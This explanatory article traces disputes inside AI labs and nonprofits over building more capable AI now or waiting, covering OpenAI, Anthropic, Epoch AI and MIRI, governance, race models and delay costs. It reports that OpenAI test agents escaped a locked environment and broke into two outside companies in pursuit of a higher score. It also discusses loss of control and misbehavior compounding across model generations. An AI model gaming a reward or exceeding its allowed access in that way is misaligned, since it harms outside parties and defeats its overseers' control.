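# How AI organizations handled internal splits between building now and waiting

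## The decision that divided AI research groups

Since 2000, groups working on advanced artificial intelligence have repeatedly divided over whether to build more capable systems immediately or wait until people understand them better. The dispute has arisen in small research nonprofits, in a London start-up that Google bought, and in the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some groups changed their purpose, while in others the losing side left and set up a rival. In 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive for reasons still in dispute and reinstated him within a week.

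*Building now* is the position that an organization should train or release more capable AI without first settling the safety questions. *Waiting* is the position that it should delay or forgo training, release or internal use until it has met stated safety conditions. Both positions respond to the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though each organization defines it a little differently.

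### Four decisions that people run together

A dispute over "building AI" can be about whether to do the research, train a larger model, use that model inside the company, or release it. People who agree on one of these decisions often disagree on the next.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, rather than to make them safer. Colleagues at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, agreed that progress was worth tracking, but this didn't settle whether to advance it. In 2025, three Epoch researchers started Mechanize, a company that makes training environments with the aim of automating work.

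Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in late 2026 over whether to train larger models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said many employees agreed that the strongest unreleased models were unsafe to release. Some of these insiders thought more work would fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public has access. In February 2026, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff got access on February 24, but Anthropic then declined to release it generally and gave it to a small number of partners for cyber defense. Some people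 at the labs would keep the strongest models internal as a rule. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

In 2022, two companies with much the same technology handled its release differently. Anthropic trained the first Claude early that year and later said it had held the model back for safety research. OpenAI also had chatbot projects and was considering a launch in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a report that Daily Sabah ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

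### What a frontier lab does, and what it costs

A frontier lab trains AI models that are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Epoch AI counted five labs leading in computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Their researchers test ideas on small models, generate artificial training data, and then commit to a large final run, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other material. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), turns the model into a usable assistant. In RL, the model tries actions and receives rewards for results that score well.

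Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs for released models. By those figures, a lab can cancel a final run and still continue most of its research, which is one reason to treat the first two decisions separately.

Spending on computing has grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the figure for 2025.

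The labs' profits do not cover these costs, so they turn to investors and lenders. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025, its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the buildout. A year after the announcement, the papers for its public share sale showed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to keep its machines busy, whatever its staff think about safety. Labs inside Google and Meta face a different constraint because they share their parent company's chips with its cloud customers and other products.

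Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend and accept human oversight. It is hard partly because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and a model can score well without doing what anyone wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in pursuit of a higher score. The harm came from testing models that had not been released, so a rule that governed only release would not have applied.

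### Who can decide

The board of directors formally makes the final decision, and OpenAI shows how much can depend on which board that is. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 it ran a capped-profit company, which the nonprofit's board controlled and whose investors could earn only limited returns. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

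The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the conditions that Attorney General Kathy Jennings attached to OpenAI's recapitalization. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

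It is unclear how much this control amounts to. The news site Transformer pointed out in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* that the two boards were almost identical when the deal closed, and described the nonprofit's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Jennings required the nonprofit to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) remained unconvinced, writing in September 2026 that the committee "supposedly" had an effective right of approval.

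Founders can keep control by other means. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board, while a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Anthropic's IPO filing created five classes of common stock and offered the public one of them, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' economic stakes are modest by comparison and split roughly evenly, so without special votes they would have had limited voting power once outside shareholders arrived, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

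Investors have mostly exerted influence through conditions. SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring like the one that followed. At Anthropic, before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's arrangement, according to an academic paper that Fortune (2026) described.

Day to day, though, the chief executive decides a great deal. According to accounts of ChatGPT's launch, Altman ordered it without a board vote. When a lab belongs to a larger company, the parent can settle matters by controlling the lab's supply of chips or the products through which a model would reach the public.

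Researchers usually have no vote, but they are hard to replace and can leave to work elsewhere. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard vocabulary for how dissatisfied members of an organization respond. *Exit* means leaving, as when a researcher resigns from a lab, and *voice* means speaking up to try to put things right, as when its staff sign a petition. Loyalty makes members more likely to stay and argue.

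Hirschman argued that voice, or objecting from within, can lose most of its force when an organization's most valuable members, or the customers who care most about quality, leave. At a lab, if the researchers most worried about safety resign, those who remain may be less inclined to object, so management hears less objection just when it might need more. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short summary of Hirschman's book, notes that departures can also act as a signal that prompts an organization to change. Which effect is stronger has to be established case by case.

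According to Hirschman, settlers who left for America soon stopped caring what became of Europe. But researchers who leave an AI lab to found another still affect the first one, because they compete with it. OpenAI, for example, hurried to release ChatGPT because of a rumor about a company that its former staff had founded.

### How far to trust the accounts

Company documents are the best record of what a lab promised and when. They include charters, safety policies, share-sale filings and system cards, the reports that labs publish on a model's abilities and risks. These documents are often more exact than the news about them. The headline of an August 2026 article, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), could suggest that all training had stopped, but the article reported a pause in "some aspects" of training. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in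 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says that RL training stopped for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, and that the largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

But companies choose what to publish. Admissions against one's own interest are usually more credible, though less reliably so in this industry. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview contains several, including that oversights had put staff at risk of underestimating the model. Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, as Bloomberg noted in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) after the company floated a global slowdown within days of filing to go public. The warnings may still be true, but the charge means that a warning is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than a delay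 that cost it money.

Lawsuits, especially Elon Musk's against OpenAI, have made internal emails and sworn testimony public. Emails written at the time are among the best evidence of what someone knew or wanted that day, though the lawyers on each side choose the ones that help their case. Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they often testify years later and have a stake in the outcome.

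Unnamed sources tell journalists things that neither companies nor courts disclose. Their accounts are more credible when there are many sources and readers have some idea who they are. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, which makes it likely that the debate she describes is real. Their accounts can't show what share of staff holds each view, because people who are alarmed have more reason to call a reporter. Resignation statements are signed, and the writer usually gives something up by making one. They also present only one side and sometimes leave things out, because departing employees may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say.

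The splits were seldom only about safety, though all these sources tend to present them that way. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for an account that To Vima republished. They found real differences of principle before the 2020 departure, as well as years of quarrels over credit, promotion and who could work on the language models. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and said that he could not work with Brockman. He also wrote a long memo distinguishing companies that serve a market from those that serve the public good. Nobody, perhaps not even the people involved, can say with confidence how much each motive mattered.

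Money complicates the later episodes in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing its training while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The episodes in order

- **2000 onward:** The Singularity Institute sets out to build smarter-than-human AI, then turns to the dangers.
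- **2014:** DeepMind's founders sell the company to Google on terms that include an ethics board.
- **2018:** OpenAI adopts a charter that says when it would stop competing and help another project.
- **2019:** OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 language model, then publishes it in steps, a practice called staged release.
- **2020–21:** Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.
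- **2021:** Google demonstrates its LaMDA chatbot but keeps it from the public.
- **2022:** Anthropic holds back the first Claude; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- **May 2024:** The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment safety team resign.
- **April 2025:** Three Epoch AI researchers launch Mechanize.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on model safeguards, and withdraws an earlier promise to stop.
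- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that its Astra model may have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy for rating dangerous capabilities.
- **Second half of 2026:** More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies sign a petition for "pacing", the labs' word for deliberate slowing short of a full stop.
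- **November 2026:** Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI tell reporters that unreleased models may be too dangerous to release.

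## The arguments for building now and for waiting

People on both sides of these splits have usually agreed that advanced AI could do enormous harm. They have disagreed about whether a group that fears the technology makes things better or worse by building it, and much of that disagreement comes from different guesses about what everyone else would do.

### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

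Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for building. Anthropic wrote that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems," partly because the worst problems may appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Two examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question for a judge. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models are very dangerous, nobody could show this convincingly without using them.

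A later experiment gives this some support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company published results from Claude agents researching whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a group without such models would have had trouble finding that out.

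So somebody needs access to frontier models, but worried researchers might study models that others have built instead of founding a company that trains them. Anthropic answered that safety also needs an institution that can put research into real systems quickly. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the post, the software researcher Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive because it left out incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, staff and the company itself would all "face enormous net incentives to accelerate." Anthropic called its position "a balancing act," conceding that safety-motivated research might speed up the release of dangerous technology.

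### Errors that nobody can take back

Anthropic's post also contains much of the case for waiting. The company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and compared the overseers of such a system to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Engineers normally learn from failures and fix what went wrong, but they may not get that chance if a system that can outwit its overseers takes control.

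Anthropic thought existing safety techniques might be nearly enough, a large scientific effort might be needed, or the problem might be essentially unsolvable, in which case nobody should develop very advanced AI. If the problem did prove unsolvable, the company promised to gather the evidence and warn others. But it admitted that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed. That would seriously weaken a strategy that relies on experiments, because years of reassuring results would prove little.

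Builders reply that waiting doesn't solve alignment either. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A commenter in the thread *Sam Altman* on the forum LessWrong had some sympathy with this, writing that if people will die because they can't learn by trial and error as usual, it isn't crazy to look for a way to make trial and error possible.

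The central question is whether the failures of weaker systems are a good guide to the failures of stronger ones. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support to each side. It was a case of reward hacking, which is a familiar kind of failure, and OpenAI could shut the prototype down and study what had happened. But the recovery owed a good deal to Hugging Face, which, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

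### Gradual release and stored-up progress

In his essay, Altman defended releasing AI as well as training it. "A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one," he argued, because it gives people and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are fairly low. Releasing weaker systems along the way would leave fewer situations in which society had "one shot to get it right."

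OpenAI promised more caution as its systems approached AGI, and said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared this to an imagined promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. A company that decides for itself when the danger has become real can keep delaying the changes it promised.

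OpenAI has since changed its view of its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, which it now describes as "outsized caution," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company had released GPT-2 gradually and was already following the step-by-step philosophy it now contrasts with that decision.

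The essay also makes an argument about speed. AGI could arrive soon or late, and progress beyond it could be slow or fast. In a passage that *Sam Altman* reproduces, OpenAI said many of its people thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow progress, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang." An overhang is computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates it with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, labs could immediately train much larger systems, and several years of progress might arrive at once.

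AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found none. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* later accepted land speed records as a partial example, though the jump didn't last. The lack of clear examples is only moderately strong evidence against the argument, since few technologies have stood still while their main ingredient kept getting cheaper. The length of the delay matters more, because chips could improve enough in five years to allow a large jump, but not in a few weeks.

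Altman's conduct also drew objections. Commenters in *Sam Altman* asked why he would raise money to manufacture more chips if he was worried about unused computing power. One wrote that ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race and made coordination harder, whatever the merits of the theory. Another defended OpenAI, which had said it postponed GPT-4 to avoid speeding things up.

### What delay costs

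In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what people give up by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might cure most of what kills them. He compared building it to heart surgery, which a patient may sensibly choose despite the risk of dying during the operation.

In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. He got the second figure by assuming that everyone's death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everybody, then launching it at once raises life expectancy when

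(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would fall to about 33%.

Bostrom counted only the interests of people already alive. He wrote in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, that he would not argue this was the correct stance. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse and a long delay matters relatively less. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, wrote about his chances of living to 65 rather than dying in an AI catastrophe first.

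In Bostrom's fuller models, waiting is sometimes the better choice too. Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate rate, fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to finish soon. In many other settings, the better choice is to pause for months or a few years once AGI-ready systems exist, because researchers could then test those systems directly. Bostrom therefore favors training systems now and waiting briefly before full deployment.

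### If others will build it anyway

People who favor building now often add that someone else would soon do the same work. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, defended that research partly by arguing that it was "increasingly overdetermined" that others would have done it. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes the argument and replies that markets become efficient only under heavy competition. When few groups are trying, it may be a long time before another group takes a step that one of them skips.

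Each side may be right about a different period. In 2019 few organizations were training very large language models, so one group's choice could matter a great deal. By late 2025 there were five leading labs, and one more group staying out would change less. This is awkward for the builders, because some of those labs had founders who believed that others would build AGI.

American labs and officials say the same about China, where models that anyone can download were closing the gap in July 2026, according to Axios. An American lab can't stop Chinese companies by staying out. But those companies also learn what is possible from each advance an American lab publishes or sells.

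If powerful AI is coming regardless, a careful lab might do some good by being among the leaders and setting an example for the others. Dario Amodei has called this a "race to the top." In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Matuschak asked why other labs would pay attention.

Whether a careful lab will stay careful under commercial pressure is a harder question. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values ..." (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). He has also said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing as a company." Also in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to stop. In 2023 OpenAI had described its cap on investors' returns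 as protection against this kind of pressure, but the cap ended in 2025.

The best argument for building now is that a lab without revenue can't stay near the frontier, where its research and example matter most. That is probably true, but the need for revenue also keeps the lab from being very cautious, and caution was its reason for being there.

### What a careful lab has to believe

An illustrative calculation makes the choice clearer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is p_i if a careful lab stays out. If it builds, it has a chance q of leading the field, in which case the risk is p_c. If another lab leads, the risk is still p_i. Joining also makes everyone hurry, which adds a to the risk. The total if the lab builds is

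q·p_c + (1 − q)·p_i + a

and this is lower than p_i only if

q(p_i − p_c) > a.

If q = 0.3, p_i = 0.20 and p_c = 0.10, building cuts the risk from 20% to 17%, before counting a, the risk added by a faster race. Building therefore helps only if a is below 0.03. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Founders have reason to be hopeful about q, but the labs' chances of leading can't add up to more than one. If five labs were equally placed, each would have q = 0.2, which lowers the limit on a to 0.02.

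The arguments about alignment and money affect how large the gap between p_i and p_c is. A builder expects a careful leader to use its lead for testing and precautions. Someone who thinks that no lab knows how to align a very powerful system, or that competition will make the careful lab behave like the rest, sees hardly any gap. If p_c were 0.19, a would have to stay below 0.003, and almost any acceleration would outweigh the benefit.

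Christiano and Conjecture in effect disagree about how much a new lab speeds up AI development. If others would soon have done the same work, the lab adds little. If it attracts investors, trains more researchers or frightens its rivals into moving faster, it may add a lot.

The formula understates the case for building because it leaves out the race to the top. If the careful lab's example lowered the risk under other leaders from 0.20 to 0.18, that would be worth another 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, and a could then be as high as 0.044. The formula also understates the case for staying out by equating it with doing nothing, when people who don't found a lab can still do safety research or press for regulation. Finally, it omits all the benefits that Bostrom counts.

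### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition adds risk. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

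A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

A team that gives up a little safety wins slightly more often, but its AI is also slightly more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team can do better by changing its choice alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the balance comes at

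s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and two teams at full enmity, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams brings the risk down to zero.

Knowing more usually makes things worse. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

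| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In a model of a race between AI teams, a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the next team allows. OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT after hearing a rumor about Anthropic somewhat resembles this pattern, though a product launch is a much smaller prize than the one in the model.

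More teams generally mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because the winner is likely to be strong, and strong teams can take precautions and still win. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

All the teams in the model have the same enmity and the same dislike of disaster. None represents the careful lab that Anthropic's founders had in mind, so the model can suggest how much harm another competitor does, but not whether that competitor's better intentions make up for the harm. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* questioned whether safety only slows a team down, since developers may need some of it for their AI to be effective at all. OpenAI similarly called discussing safety and capabilities separately a "false dichotomy."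 If that's right, competition gives labs some reason to do safety work, but that work also improves their products and speeds up the race.

### What automated research changes

By 2026 the labs were using AI to do a large part of their own research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic also regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

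Judgment about what to try next was improving more slowly. Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still saw a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

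If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow quickly, which gives labs another reason to stay in front. Models can also do safety research, as in the experiment on supervising stronger systems. But a flaw in one model might pass to the successor it trains. Anthropic warned that today's rare misbehavior could compound over generations of models until people lost control. David Krueger, who runs the AI nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand this work over completely to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

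Anthropic also found that human code review was holding up the rest of its work, so a lab under pressure can gain time by checking less. The case for gradual release is weaker too, because the public sees larger steps if much of the progress happens inside the labs between releases.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* goes further than the evidence when it forecasts that innovation will take "literally seconds" instead of months. Anthropic expected computing power to limit the pace of research even if AI did all of it, because experiments would still need computers.

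### Whether a lab can slow down alone

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. It argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish little else. Anthropic expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would require labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that cheated might take the lead.

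Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, though all would be safer if they stopped together. The lab employees who signed the petition for pacing asked the US government to support work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

Some critics doubted Anthropic's proposal. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic did give up little by making the offer at the time, because nobody could verify a slowdown and hold the company to it. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats the idea as a repeat of earlier alarms about AI. It points out that US unemployment was only 4.3% despite predictions that AI would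 eliminate all jobs, though low unemployment is weak evidence about whether people could lose control of AI.

Bostrom listed ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programs, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Labs would also learn more about their rivals from inspections, and in the race model that knowledge increases the danger. But the teams in that model have no agreement with each other, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that coordination could let teams avoid the race to the bottom altogether.

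A lab can sometimes slow down alone, at least for a short time, despite the claim that none can. In the race model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, and the second team has no reason to cut safety to catch up. Bostrom calls slowing down in this way "burning lead" and finds it relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor draws level. OpenAI partially paused training in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals. But Bostrom estimated early that year that the leading lab was ahead by only "a small number of months," so a lab that wanted to wait longer and stay ahead would need the others to wait too.

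## Two research nonprofits that divided over building: the Singularity Institute and Epoch AI

Unlike the companies that argue about slowing down, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Epoch AI never trained a frontier model, yet each divided over whether to help bring one about. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first aimed to build AI and then came to favor waiting. At Epoch AI, three people who wanted to build left and started a company.

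### A plan to finish by 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was 20 when he published his proposal for the institute, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). It described a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. He wanted it built by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought waiting was the dangerous choice because nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he hoped a superhuman mind would prevent that. He was prepared to oppose attempts to regulate AI development, or to evade the rules if they passed.

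Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Malo Bourgon writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders assumed greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. If that were true, nobody would need to settle safety questions before building it.

The assumption didn't last long. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent. At this stage he treated safety as part of the design rather than a reason to wait, and he still expected the institute to start writing code once it had the money.

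In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled looking again at his 1997 AI proposals in late 2002 and seeing that the risks he had been willing to run would have been fatal. He decided that he had to stop and admit he didn't know how to do this yet. That was hard to admit in a field that respected working code. He wrote that "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon" when you tell people you aren't ready to write any.

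He also answered those who feared that a careless rival would build AI first. He thought AI builders could easily imagine a headline announcing that someone had beaten them, but didn't feel the same fear that their own mistake might kill everybody. He wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve," meaning that a project could be the best available and still not be good enough.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that anyone trying to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and take longer than whoever built the first powerful AI. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building powerful AI faster without knowing that the result would be good. Legg's prediction about speed has held up well so far, since AI has advanced much faster than MIRI's work on alignment. But it doesn't resolve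 Yudkowsky's question, which was whether a project should go ahead if it couldn't do so safely.

The essay describes its writer's own change of mind six years after it happened, and the institute seems to have changed more gradually. Until 2006, its stated purpose on its tax forms was still to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence," according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2008 it helped pay for someone else's attempt to build AGI.

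### The disagreement with Ben Goertzel

That attempt was OpenCog, an open-source project based on software from Ben Goertzel's company Novamente. Goertzel took the title of director of research while the institute was funding him, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus. Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. He described this in an October 2010 essay on the site of IEET, a technology think tank, and by his account the parting was friendly.

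Most of the essay attacks what Goertzel called the institute's "Scary Idea," that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for it, so he assembled one. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them. A sufficiently capable AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. Unless it had a provably safe design, it would probably not respect people's right to exist.

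Goertzel found the first step fairly plausible but doubted the others. He argued that human values had changed throughout history and seemed robust. He expected AI to progress gradually toward the level at which it could improve itself explosively. He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof, because it would depend on assumptions about the physical world and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody had.

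His alternative was to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then decide together what to do next, including whether to pause. Meanwhile, people were dying whom AGI might help to save, a loss that Bostrom later tried to calculate.

The frontier labs now work in much this way, studying systems as they build them. Goertzel's last step, stopping, has proved harder. He assumed that people could stop if the experiments gave them reason to, but Anthropic argued in 2026 that one lab stopping alone would achieve little.

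Because the institute chose not to build, donors also had no product to judge it by. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute on behalf of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about its past competence, or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

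### Keeping the research private

The institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and focused on mathematical problems, such as how an AI could reason about a world that contains it. In 2017 it added software experiments. Researchers hoped to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks.

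In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of MIRI's results would stay private unless someone specifically decided to release them. He gave practical reasons, such as the time it takes to explain half-formed ideas, but he also worried that a better understanding of alignment might help people build more capable AI.

Soares illustrated the worry with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower limits for each result, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them widely. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Discoveries of that kind might speed up the work MIRI feared, and Soares thought it very difficult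 to know beforehand which kind MIRI's would be.

The worry also affected how people thought. Researchers at MIRI reported avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew their ideas would stay private. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and raise money. He accepted these drawbacks because he thought secrecy would speed up the research.

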